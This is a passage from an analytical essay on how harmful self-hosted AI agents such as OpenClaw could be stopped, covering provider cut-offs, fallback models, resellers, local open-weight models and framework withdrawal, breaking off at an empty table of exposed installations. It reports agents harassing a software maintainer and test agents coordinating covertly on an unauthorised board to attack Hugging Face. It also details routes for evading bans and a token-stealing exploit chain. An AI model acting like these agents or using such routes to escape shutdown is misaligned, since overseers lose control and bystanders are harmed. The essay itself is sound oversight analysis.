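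Even when a system refuses actions by default, an agent can keep doing whatever its operator has approved. Permissions that expire would stop this if the operator stopped paying attention. For example, access to an email account might end after 24 hours unless a person renewed it. In the matplotlib case, the operator left the agent largely unattended, and with expiring permissions it would have stopped if the operator did nothing. A person has to renew the permissions, because many online services already issue short-lived access tokens that software can renew by itself. NVIDIA's announcement of OpenShell describes approvals, but not permissions that expire.

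OpenClaw's current defaults are more permissive. Unless someone turns the setting off, an agent taking instructions on Telegram may post to Discord if the operator has set up that destination. Installations where no one has chosen a setting get the permissive one when they update. The limits on sub-agents cap how many can run at once but do little to restrict what each one may do.

All of these controls depend on the operator. The operator has to install the sandbox, write a narrow policy and refuse the agent's requests to widen it, and can remove it all later. GoClaw even lets operators switch off its emergency phrase, though it advises against this. An operator who wants an agent to harass someone has no reason to use these controls, and the target cannot impose them from outside.

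If an agent runs on a rented machine, the hosting company can suspend the machine without the operator's consent. But the company first has to learn which customer's machine the agent is on, and an operator who has kept a copy of the agent's files can set it up again elsewhere. For an agent on a home computer, the nearest equivalent is the internet provider, which would have to disconnect the whole household.

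## Cutting off the commercial model

A model provider can disable an agent without finding the operator or reaching the operator's computer, because the agent needs a model's answer to choose each step. In February 2026, the journalist Benj Edwards argued in Ars Technica that Anthropic and OpenAI had a kill switch for most OpenClaw agents and could stop many of them at once. Most of those agents ran on the two companies' models, and each company could see how customers used its models and cancel their access. Edwards expected this power to shrink as the models that people run at home improved.

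Edwards and Shambaugh could both have been right. Each company could cut off only its own customers, so neither was the central actor that Shambaugh found missing, and even together they could not have stopped agents running on other models. It is unclear how many agents use other models. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) calls Claude the "engine of choice" for open-source agents, but operators don't have to tell anyone which model they use.

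### What the provider sees

Every call to the model includes the whole prompt, so the provider receives the agent's personality file, the emails it has read and the commands it tries to run. The provider also knows when and how often requests arrive. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

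The provider learns what happens on the operator's computer only if the agent reports it in a later call. A script the agent leaves running in the background makes no calls to the model, so the provider cannot see what it does. If an operator divides the work among several companies, as the one in the matplotlib case did, each company sees only part of it.

Even so, the company whose model wrote the post attacking Shambaugh probably had strong evidence, because it had received the agent's instructions and produced the text that later appeared on the blog. If the company kept its customers' requests for a few days, its staff could have searched them for a sentence from the post and found the account. Shambaugh could have sent the same complaint to each large provider without knowing which one was involved.

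The provider would also have needed grounds to act. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits harassing or intimidating people and makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, so an operator could not avoid a ban by claiming that the agent had acted on its own.

### What it can cancel, and whom it can hit by mistake

Anthropic's safeguards can block a single answer while the model is producing it. If the company suspects a violation, it may also warn the customer or slow, suspend, or terminate their access. A suspension stops every agent on the account, including any that did nothing wrong.

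In August 2026, a British AI consultant noticed that something was using up his Claude subscription while his own software was idle, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic found that somebody had used a stolen session key to create access tokens, and that the account was connected to a suspicious service that handled other people's requests. The company temporarily blocked the account, ended all its sessions and cancelled the tokens. That shut out the intruders, but it also stopped the consultant's own agents, which he used for almost every process in his business, and disrupted work for his clients. If one of the strangers using his account had been running a harmful agent, the billing details would have pointed to the consultant.

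Automatic detection makes other mistakes. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, describes a fault in how Anthropic recognised outside agent software. According to a programmer's test, mentioning OpenClaw in a recent code change could make Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, refuse requests or charge extra. Anthropic's support staff first told an affected customer that they could not compensate him. After posts about the fault drew more than two million views, an employee apologised and promised affected users a refund and a month's credit.

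In another case, a user said OpenAI had banned his account for cyber abuse after he used its coding agent, Codex, to examine the software of Samsung televisions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes an OpenAI engineer who called such blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem. Taking apart the software of a device one owns can look like preparing an attack on it. Similarly, until it starts writing, an agent researching somebody before a job interview may make the same requests as one preparing to attack them.

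Harmful agents are probably rare, so even an accurate filter could flag more ordinary customers than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider serves 100,000 agents and 100 of them are harassing people. A filter that catches 90% of the harassers and wrongly flags 1% of the other agents would flag 90 harassers and 999 ordinary customers. Staff could check each flagged account before suspending it, but the harassment would continue in the meantime. Suspending all the flagged accounts at once would cut off about eleven innocent customers for each harasser.

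### The restrictions of 2026

Providers have already acted against OpenClaw users as a group, though for a different reason. An agent's operator can pay for a commercial model by the token, through an API key, or with a fixed monthly subscription, which is meant mainly for people using the provider's own apps. OpenClaw could log in with a subscription, which gave operators far more use of the model than the same money would have bought through an API key.

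In mid-February, developers who paid for Google's coding platform, Antigravity, began reporting sudden suspensions. One of them complained in *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the system blocked people without first warning them or slowing them down. The developer guessed that the system recognised OpenClaw by the name the program sends to servers, or by some signature in the program file.

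Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers. VentureBeat's reporting shows that he meant heavy use through outside tools, and Google did not present the restrictions as a security measure. Mohan conceded some users had not known they were breaking the terms. Some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google DeepMind said it had cut off only Antigravity. On 27 February, according to PiunikaWeb, Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. It still prohibited using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login and told people to use an API key instead.

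Anthropic's restrictions took longer and changed direction several times. According to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a change on Anthropic's servers early in the year suddenly stopped OpenClaw and similar tools from working with Claude subscriptions. In mid-February the company revised its terms to allow subscription logins only in Claude Code and on its own website. A programmer complained in travis.media's *How to Switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT (And Why Everyone Is)* that nobody at Anthropic would confirm whether this covered OpenClaw.

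On 4 April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plan's allowance with OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the company had not built its subscriptions for such tools and had to manage its capacity. Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they bought extra usage or supplied an API key, and Anthropic offered them a one-time credit equal to a month's fee. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had tried to negotiate but said he had won only a week's delay. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source.

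The price increase was large for many operators. The Next Web reported that an agent running all day could use the equivalent of $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, which must describe extreme cases. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, the analyst called himself a demanding user and put his own costs at $25 to $50 a day, which he found unacceptable. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, compared with $200 for the most expensive Claude subscription The Next Web mentioned.

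Four weeks later, OpenAI did the opposite. On 2 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could log in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* put the cost at $23 a month, including $3 for a service that hosts part of the setup. OpenAI, by then Steinberger's employer, also supported the foundation behind OpenClaw.

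By mid-May, Anthropic had announced that it would let subscribers use outside agents again, but with a separate monthly credit. According to VentureBeat, the credit was a hard cap and unused amounts would expire. Anthropic paused the new system on 15 June, the day it was due to start, and about two hours after the announcement, according to 字母榜. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that use through third-party apps would still count towards the ordinary subscription limits for the time being. In October the company added monthly API credits to some plans.

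The evidence of how users responded is mostly anecdotal. OpenClaw users planned to move to ChatGPT after Anthropic changed its terms in February, and in May some critics of the credit plan said they were switching to Codex. Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would drop support for Google. None of these reports includes a count of the people who switched, paid more or gave up.

These events show that a provider can recognise a popular framework's traffic and change the rules for it on a chosen date. They are weaker evidence that a provider could cut off agents to prevent harm. Both companies left an approved route open, so operators willing to pay could keep using the same model on the same day. Nobody had to find out how well the detection worked against people determined to avoid it, and a program can easily give a server a false name. Both companies also sorted customers by the software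 they used, so they would have blocked a harmless agent that sorted its owner's email through a subscription but allowed one that harassed a stranger through an API key.

Companies' business interests may also change in an emergency. OpenAI gained customers by admitting agents that Anthropic had turned away. If Anthropic had cut them off because of a wave of attacks by agents, a rival that admitted the same operators would have shared the blame.

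### How agents change providers

Losing a model doesn't have to interrupt an agent's work for long. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, when a call fails because of a temporary fault, OpenClaw first retries the same model. If that doesn't work, it tries any other login the operator has at the same provider, and then the next model on a list the operator has written. An operator might list Claude first, a GPT model second, and the open-weight Kimi K2 third.

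OpenClaw can also switch to its configured fallback models when an account is restricted. It does this for scheduled jobs and for the agent's default model, but it does not replace a model that the user has chosen for a particular session. Unattended work may therefore continue after a cut-off, while a conversation in which the user picked the model stops with an error.

Hermes, the rival framework, has a similar system. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* explains that Hermes can rotate several API keys for one provider and switch to another provider mid-session. The triggers include authentication failures, which a cancelled key normally produces. The makers of both frameworks present these functions as protection against outages and usage limits, but the functions work equally well for an operator whom a provider has banned.

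Resellers make switching even easier. A service such as OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account, so an operator can change models without signing up anywhere else. The company behind the model usually receives the request under the reseller's credentials and may not know who the final customer is. Cutting off the reseller would cut off all its customers. The reseller, however, can close one operator's account, which ends their access to every model they were using through it.

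Some resellers sell access without the providers' permission. Anthropic's policy now prohibits services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the software in use. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), a Russian news report, dates these rules to 12 November 2026. In August, IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026) reported that reselling or sharing subscriptions would trigger OpenAI's risk controls. An operator who buys access this way appears to the provider as someone else, possibly someone whose account was stolen.

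A short calculation shows how much switching matters. The share of agents still running after a cut-off is one minus the agents lost. To find the agents lost, take each provider that cuts off its customers, multiply its share of all agents by the fraction of its users who do not switch, and add up the results:

surviving share = 1 − Σ (provider's share × fraction of its users who do not switch)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one provider serves 50% of all self-hosted agents, a second serves 30%, and the remaining 20% run on open-weight models that nobody cuts off. If only the first provider cuts off its agents and 60% of its users switch, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all agents stop running. If both providers cut off their agents and 40% of their users switch to open-weight models, (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.6 = 48% stop running.

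The fraction that switches also grows over time. In the first minute, only the cut-off agents with a working fallback keep running. If 20% of the two providers' users had one, 36% of all agents would still be running just after the joint cut-off. This would rise to 52% once another 20% of those users had found a new model by hand. A joint cut-off could therefore be most useful for gaining time, for example to warn the targets of an attack.

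The average also obscures differences between operators, since someone who expects a ban has more reason to prepare for one than someone whose agent files receipts. If 90% of the harmful operators in this example switched, 92% of the harmful agents would keep running, even though nearly half of all agents had stopped. The formula also counts each agent as either running or stopped, but an agent whose work is spread over several companies would lose only some of its abilities.

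### Identifying customers and sharing reports

Anthropic's policy forbids banned customers from returning through another account, but the company can enforce this only if it recognises them. A new email address and a different payment card may be enough to avoid detection. Providers could make this harder by checking customers' identities before issuing API keys, much as banks do before opening accounts.

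Model providers already check some customers. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which people with legitimate reasons to do sensitive work in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Its terms for schools require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. In both cases, Anthropic asks for more information when it has a particular reason. Checking everyone who runs an agent would affect far more people, including many who have done nothing to attract attention and would rather not give a technology company their identity documents.

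Identity checks would help victims mainly by making it harder for an abusive operator to return the day after a provider closes their account. They do less against stolen accounts and unauthorised resellers, because the verified customer is not the person running the agent. The checks also push operators who dislike them towards companies that don't check, so the effect depends on how many providers take part.

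Providers could also tell one another about operators they have banned. Otherwise, each company has to discover the same abuse for itself, and an operator who uses four providers can lose access to them one at a time. To match customers across companies, providers would need a shared identifier, since OpenAI can't recognize a customer from an Anthropic account number. A verified name would work, which is one reason to combine this proposal with identity verification.

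Providers could also recognize a banned agent by its files, since it sends the same ones to every provider it uses. The provider that banned it could share a distinctive passage from its SOUL.md file, or the names of the accounts it posts from, and others could search their own traffic for them. This would catch a careless operator, or one whose agent switched providers automatically, but an operator who knew about the practice could rewrite the file in a few minutes.

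Shared reports would also spread mistakes. The man who examined his televisions might have lost access to every large model instead of one, because of a block that OpenAI's own engineer called accidental. A provider would need to see and check some of the evidence before acting on a report, and the customer would need a way to appeal. Both take time, during which an agent with a fallback model can keep running.

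### When one company controls everything

OpenAI faced a simpler version of the problem in July 2026, when agents it was testing on cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI ran both the model and the agents, so it did not have to identify a customer or ask another company for help, and the agents had no outside operators who could move them to a different model.

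The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI alone had the power to stop the agents throughout, but it first had to connect an attack on someone else's servers with its own test. The victim of a self-hosted agent first has to find the right provider, which then has to look for one account among all its customers.

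## Running the model at home

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no provider that could cancel their access. Setup takes little work. The operator downloads the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and a free program to run them, such as llama.cpp or Ollama. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a programmer's test of Google's Gemma 4 models on a laptop, shows that llama.cpp answers requests at an address on the same computer. The program uses the same format as OpenAI's servers and needs no API key, so an agent framework can treat the local model as one more provider. In Hermes, according to Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center*, the operator opens the provider setting, picks "local" and chooses a model to download.

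Because the agent's requests to the model never leave the computer, no company can search them, refuse an answer or suspend an account.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's publisher loses control of a copy once someone downloads it. The first time an operator runs a Gemma model, llama.cpp downloads it from Hugging Face and saves it to the operator's disk, then loads that copy on later runs. If Google withdrew Gemma and Hugging Face deleted the model's page, new users would have to find a copy elsewhere, but existing copies would keep working.

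Recalling a model would mean finding and deleting every copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which fits on one external drive. The models that people run at home are often under 20 GB and fit on a memory stick. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that even a company that had never released a model could not prove it had deleted the model, because training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. If a developer shared weights with only a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they would struggle to confirm that they had. He calls the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse.

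Barnett writes about governments that want to halt AI development, and about models far more dangerous than the one that attacked Shambaugh. His proposed regime would let people keep running today's models. But a model's file is equally easy to copy whether or not the model is dangerous, so his argument about recall also applies to the models behind today's agents. The remaining options are to restrict the release of weights or to control hardware by tracking chips. Hardware is harder to control for running models than for training them. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run.

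### How much memory a model needs

Most people don't own even a few such processors, and memory is usually what limits them. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the computer's fast memory, along with the text it is working on:

memory in GB ≈ (billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory for the context

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. Publishers usually release weights at 16 bits per parameter, and home users shrink them by quantisation, which rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits. Using 4 bits cuts the memory needed to a quarter, but the model loses some accuracy because each parameter can take only 16 different values.

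At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 32 × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 GB of memory. That fits on a Mac mini with 24 GB. TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw* prices this machine at $999 and recommends it for models of 13 to 34 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters, needs 1,050 × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 GB. Eleven Mac minis with 48 GB each could hold it, but they would cost over $15,000 and leave almost no memory for the context.

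Real model files are larger than the formula's estimates. The table compares those estimates with the sizes given in Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Formula at 4 bits | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 4 GB | 4.9 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 10.5 GB | 14 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 13.5 GB | 17 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 35 GB | 43 GB |
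| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | 500 GB | about 600 GB |

The reported sizes are a fifth to a third above the formula, partly because compressed files keep some of the numbers at higher precision. A 32-billion-parameter model will therefore probably take about 20 GB, leaving only around 4 GB on a 24 GB Mac mini for the context, the operating system and the gateway. In the Gemma 4 test, the model could use only about 28 GB of a laptop's 36 GB. When other jobs had left only 6 to 11 GB free, loading a 10 GB model caused some of those jobs to be killed, so the remaining tests did not include the two larger models.

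Models can be compressed below 4 bits per parameter. In November 2026, Edge0 (2026) released a model with 145 billion parameters that it says runs on a laptop with a peak memory use of 29 GB. Unless the software keeps part of the model outside memory, that is 1.6 bits per parameter, enough to distinguish about three values. Edge0 also claims results that rival frontier cloud models, but independent tests would be needed to show how much of the model's performance remains after such heavy compression.

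### Speed, and why agents need more than chat

To produce each token, a computer running an ordinary model has to read all the model's parameters from memory, so its speed depends mainly on how fast it can read them. Engadget's figures for the DGX Spark, a $3,999 computer that Nvidia sells to AI developers, show this. It produced 38 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B and 4.42 with the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's file is 8.8 times the size, and the speed fell by a factor of 8.6.

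Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, run faster than other models of the same size because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion per token, and it reached 205 tokens a second on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. The whole model still has to fit in memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

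Five to ten tokens a second is fast enough for conversation because it keeps pace with reading, but an agent may write thousands of tokens that nobody reads before it acts. Epoch AI, a research institute, noted in August 2025 that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens per answer. That takes under two minutes at 205 tokens a second and an hour and a quarter at 4.42. A person waiting for a reply would give up, but an operator who leaves an agent working overnight, or who wants to harass somebody, might not mind the delay.

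Context takes up memory that the model also needs, and this is a bigger problem for agents than for chats. A chat may start with one question, but an agent's prompt includes its workspace files, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. Epoch AI estimated what would fit on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory (about 22.4 GiB, a slightly larger unit). A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would take 13.6 GiB, the working memory for 8,000 tokens of context would take 6.6 GiB, and other software would take 2 GiB, which together would nearly fill the card. For the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, the estimated limit was about 40 billion parameters.

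Epoch AI estimated that a context of 20,000 tokens needs 15 GiB of working memory. By the same arithmetic, that reduces the largest model that fits on the RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Some techniques reduce this memory use, and the laptop in the Gemma 4 test was set to a context of about 33,000 tokens. But sub-agents need more memory, and OpenClaw allows five per session by default. When llama.cpp handles four requests at once, it can divide one context of 16,384 tokens into four of 4,096. A small context also fills sooner, so the software has to summarise older messages more often, and an instruction like the one Yue gave her email agent is more likely to get lost.

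### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models, regardless of size, are only a few months behind closed models. Epoch AI reported that the lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag was six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

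Other measurements from 2026 are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October. It also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue.

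These lags are for the strongest open models, which can be as large as the 600 GB Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's August 2025 study found that models that fit on one gaming card lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, a little over seven months on two sets of exam questions, and 12.4 months on a ranking by users' preferences. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer.

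Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a sparse Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters. That model is small enough to run on a gaming card when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 had scored ten months earlier. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true lag could be shorter than the scores suggest.

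General scores are also a poor guide to whether a model can finish a task. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026) compares the model of that name, a sparse one with 3 billion active parameters, with Gemma 4 31B on three tests closer to an agent's work. The Qwen model scored 73.4 to Gemma's 52.0 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. It scored 51.5 to 42.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and 37.0 to 18.1 on MCPMark, which tests the use of outside tools and services.

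Small errors that accumulate can explain such low scores on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only about 36% of the time. A similar pattern appeared in the Gemma 4 test, on a much smaller scale. The smallest version passed all 14 checks of single tool calls, but only three of the six that required it to work in a loop as an agent. Letting it reason before answering raised that to five. But with the largest version, reasoning first cut the number of working JavaScript functions from ten out of ten to five and increased the time from 51 seconds to 14 minutes.

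### Edwards's forecast

In February 2026, Benj Edwards expected providers to lose some of their power over OpenClaw agents because, within a year or two, a home computer might be able to run a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. His forecast covers February 2027 to February 2028, so evidence from late 2026 can only show whether it is on track.

Open-weight models have caught up with Opus 4.5, which scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Opus 4.5's release, but it is too large for an ordinary home computer. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored five points below Opus 4.5, and its successor, Qwen 3.6 Flash, gained only 0.3 points in two months. For scale, OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 more than eight months apart, and their scores differ by eight points.

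The result is more favorable in the April 2026 rankings from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Engadget cites. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 almost exactly level with Opus 4.5. Together, these results would mean that a model needing 17 to 20 GB had reached Edwards's mark within three months of his forecast, but the comparison is rough because the two indexes are based on different tests. By then, the frontier models in the Artificial Analysis rankings had reached 57.

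People who use these models for work are more cautious. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) responds to claims that Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters were "near-Opus". Ellis runs a small software company and says his professional graphics card, an RTX 6000 Pro, paid for itself in two or three months. Even so, he doesn't trust the model unsupervised, because it falls into endless loops and makes things up, especially when he compresses it to fit a consumer card. Benchmark scores for hosted versions may not reflect these failures, which matter a great deal for self-hosted agents because many operators leave them running unattended for hours.

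In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a new, more efficient model as capable as GLM-5.2. He called this estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 is probably stronger than Opus 4.5, so if Osman is right, Edwards's forecast will come true on time. I think a home model will likely match Opus 4.5 on benchmarks by then, but I'm much less certain that it will be as reliable unsupervised.

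An agent can also do harm with a weaker model than Opus 4.5. The attack on Shambaugh needed only a small code change, a few command-line searches and a blog post. Even small Gemma models handle single tool calls well, so a home model of late 2026 could probably have done the same, but more slowly and with more mistakes. An operator running a campaign of false accusations may not mind the mistakes.

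### Renting an open-weight model

An operator can also use an open-weight model without owning the hardware for it. The Forrester analyst who had found his daily Claude costs unacceptable switched his OpenClaw agent to Kimi 2.5 through the reseller OpenRouter. Forrester reports that this cut his costs by a factor of about 20. He still planned to try a local Gemma model, but his graphics card had a memory fault.

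His agent no longer depended on Anthropic, but it still depended on companies that could cut it off, since a host that sells answers by the token can close a customer's account. Unlike with a closed model, however, several hosts can offer the same weights. Epoch AI's test records show that it ran Kimi and GLM models through companies including Fireworks and Together. If one host bans an operator, another can supply the same model, and the agent should behave much as before. Stopping that operator would require action by all the hosts, or by a reseller through which the operator reaches them.

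An operator could also rent a server with graphics cards and install the model on it. The company that owns the server would not normally see the prompts, but it could still suspend the machine.

| Where the open-weight model runs | Who receives the prompts | Who else could cut it off | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a host that sells answers by the token | The host, and any reseller in between | The host or the reseller | Any that a host offers |
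| On a server the operator rents | Normally nobody | The company that owns the server | As large as the operator can pay for |
| On the operator's own computer | Nobody | Nobody, short of cutting its power | What fits in memory |

The limit in the last row varies a lot. TechRadar mentions mini PCs with 64 GB, from about $800, that have run models of 120 billion parameters at usable speeds, but says the Raspberry Pi 5 can't run any meaningful local model.

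### How many agents run at home

Nobody seems to have published a count of OpenClaw agents by the kind of model they use. A count would be hard to produce because an agent with a local model leaves no record with any company, whereas a reseller can count the tokens its customers buy.

The limited evidence suggests that most OpenClaw agents use models running elsewhere. Several of the setups TechRadar recommends, such as an $80 Raspberry Pi or a rented server with a few gigabytes of memory, lack the memory to run a capable model. Thousands of people have deployed OpenClaw through ready-made templates on Railway, a hosting service whose cheapest suitable plan costs $5 a month.

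Even operators with good computers often use a model that runs elsewhere. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* describes running the agent on a recent MacBook Pro but connecting it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw's default models in early 2026 were Claude Opus and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, which takes 43 GB, too much for most home machines. *January 2026*, an issue of Hyperlocal's newsletter on local AI, reported that some people were already running OpenClaw entirely on their own hardware with gpt-oss-120b. By October, Tom's Guide was telling ordinary readers how to run a local agent on a laptop, and recommended 32 to 64 GB of memory.

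The effect of a cut-off depends heavily on how many open-weight agents run on their owners' hardware rather than on rented models. In the previous section's invented example, 20% of agents ran on open-weight models that nobody cut off, and 52% of all agents survived a joint cut-off. If three-quarters of those open-weight agents rented their models, only 5% of all agents would run on their owners' hardware. If the hosts of those rented models then joined the cut-off, and one in ten of the affected operators could move to a home model, 5% + (95% × 0.1) = 14.5% of agents would keep running. The agents that moved would be using weaker models, while those already running at home would be unaffected.

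## Withdrawing or patching the framework

An agent with a local model doesn't depend on any provider, but it still needs a framework. The people who publish OpenClaw's code can therefore affect agents that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot reach. But they mostly influence future downloads, because a change reaches an existing agent only when its operator installs it.

### What the OpenClaw Foundation controls

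The foundation is an American non-profit with a small paid staff. According to the unofficial blog Remote OpenClaw, Steinberger gave it the GitHub repository, the packages on npm (an online library from which people install the program), the domain names, the trademarks and the ClawHub skill registry. The foundation's own announcement, published by OpenClaw, does not list these assets. It says that Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI, one of the foundation's major donors.

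With these assets the foundation could delete the main repository, stop publishing new versions, remove a skill from the registry, or object when somebody else uses the OpenClaw name. It cannot take back code it has already released. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the software, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The licence has no expiry date and no termination clause. If the foundation put a future version under stricter terms, people could keep developing the last MIT version on their own.

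Many people already have a copy of OpenClaw in one of the project's forks, and when an owner deletes a public repository, GitHub leaves the public forks in place. Somebody has also posted a renamed version, OpenSkyNet, on Hugging Face, where its manual page for the *update* command still gives the command as "openclaw update". Companies build on the code too. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with open-weight models, and Microsoft uses OpenClaw technology in its Scout agents.

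The foundation has even less control over rival frameworks. Besides Hermes, operators can choose NanoClaw, which runs agents in containers (isolated packages of software), or ZeroClaw, a single small program. Moving an agent is fairly easy because OpenClaw stores the agent's personality and memory in plain text files. The documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) includes a guide for people switching from Hermes, and an operator could move the same kind of files from OpenClaw to Hermes.

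### Removing the code from GitHub

Installed copies would keep working after a withdrawal, just as downloaded model weights would, because the gateway does not need the foundation's approval to start. If the repository, the npm packages and ClawHub were all taken down, update checks would fail and operators could not fetch new skills, but scheduled jobs, model calls and tools would work as before.

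Withdrawing the code would also end official security fixes. Existing agents would keep running with any unpatched flaws until the maintainers of a fork took over the repairs.

Authorities and companies have tried to withdraw other published code, with little success. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the American recording industry complained. Users posted copies elsewhere within days, and GitHub restored the project about three weeks later, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued its case. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, and GitHub took down its code. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, republished a copy. The Treasury then clarified that the sanctions did not forbid people to share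 the code, and GitHub restored it. The service never stopped, because it ran on the many computers that maintain the Ethereum network. Fewer people used it in the months after the sanctions, but fear of penalties can explain that better than a shortage of code.

### How owners responded to a security fix

OpenClaw has never tried to switch off its users' agents, but it has repeatedly asked users to replace faulty versions. These requests are an easy test of whether users act on a central notice, because a security fix protects the user who installs it. Users would have less reason to install a version that restricted their agents.

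The best-documented fix is for CVE-2026-25253, a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Operators manage a gateway through a web page called the Control UI, which stores a secret token that gives access to the gateway. The page's web address could specify a gateway, and the page would connect to it without checking it. An attacker could therefore make a link that specified the attacker's own server. When the operator clicked it, the page connected to that server and sent it the token. The attacker could then log in to the real gateway, loosen its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that this worked even if the gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, because the operator's browser made the outgoing connection.

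Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) dates its release to 30 January, while the news site HEAL Security gives 29 January. The public record of the flaw, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, appeared on 1 February and lists every earlier version as vulnerable. Operators thus had two or three days to update before the record was published.

Several security firms then counted the installations they could see from the internet. On 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", which use the project's two earlier names. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes how the firm Bitsight scanned the whole public internet daily for programs answering on port 18789, the numbered channel OpenClaw uses by default.

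SecurityScorecard, which rates firms' defences, identified OpenClaw by its browser-tab icons, security certificates and domain names. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a third-party check of the company's report, confirmed two of the three icons against OpenClaw's code and found the method sound. Simonovich (2026), at Cato Networks, made a later count using the search engine Shodan, and CyberDesserts (2026) published another in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. In March, VentureBeat watched another Cato researcher, Etay Maor, run a live search on Censys.

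| Source | Date in 2026 | Method | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|---|
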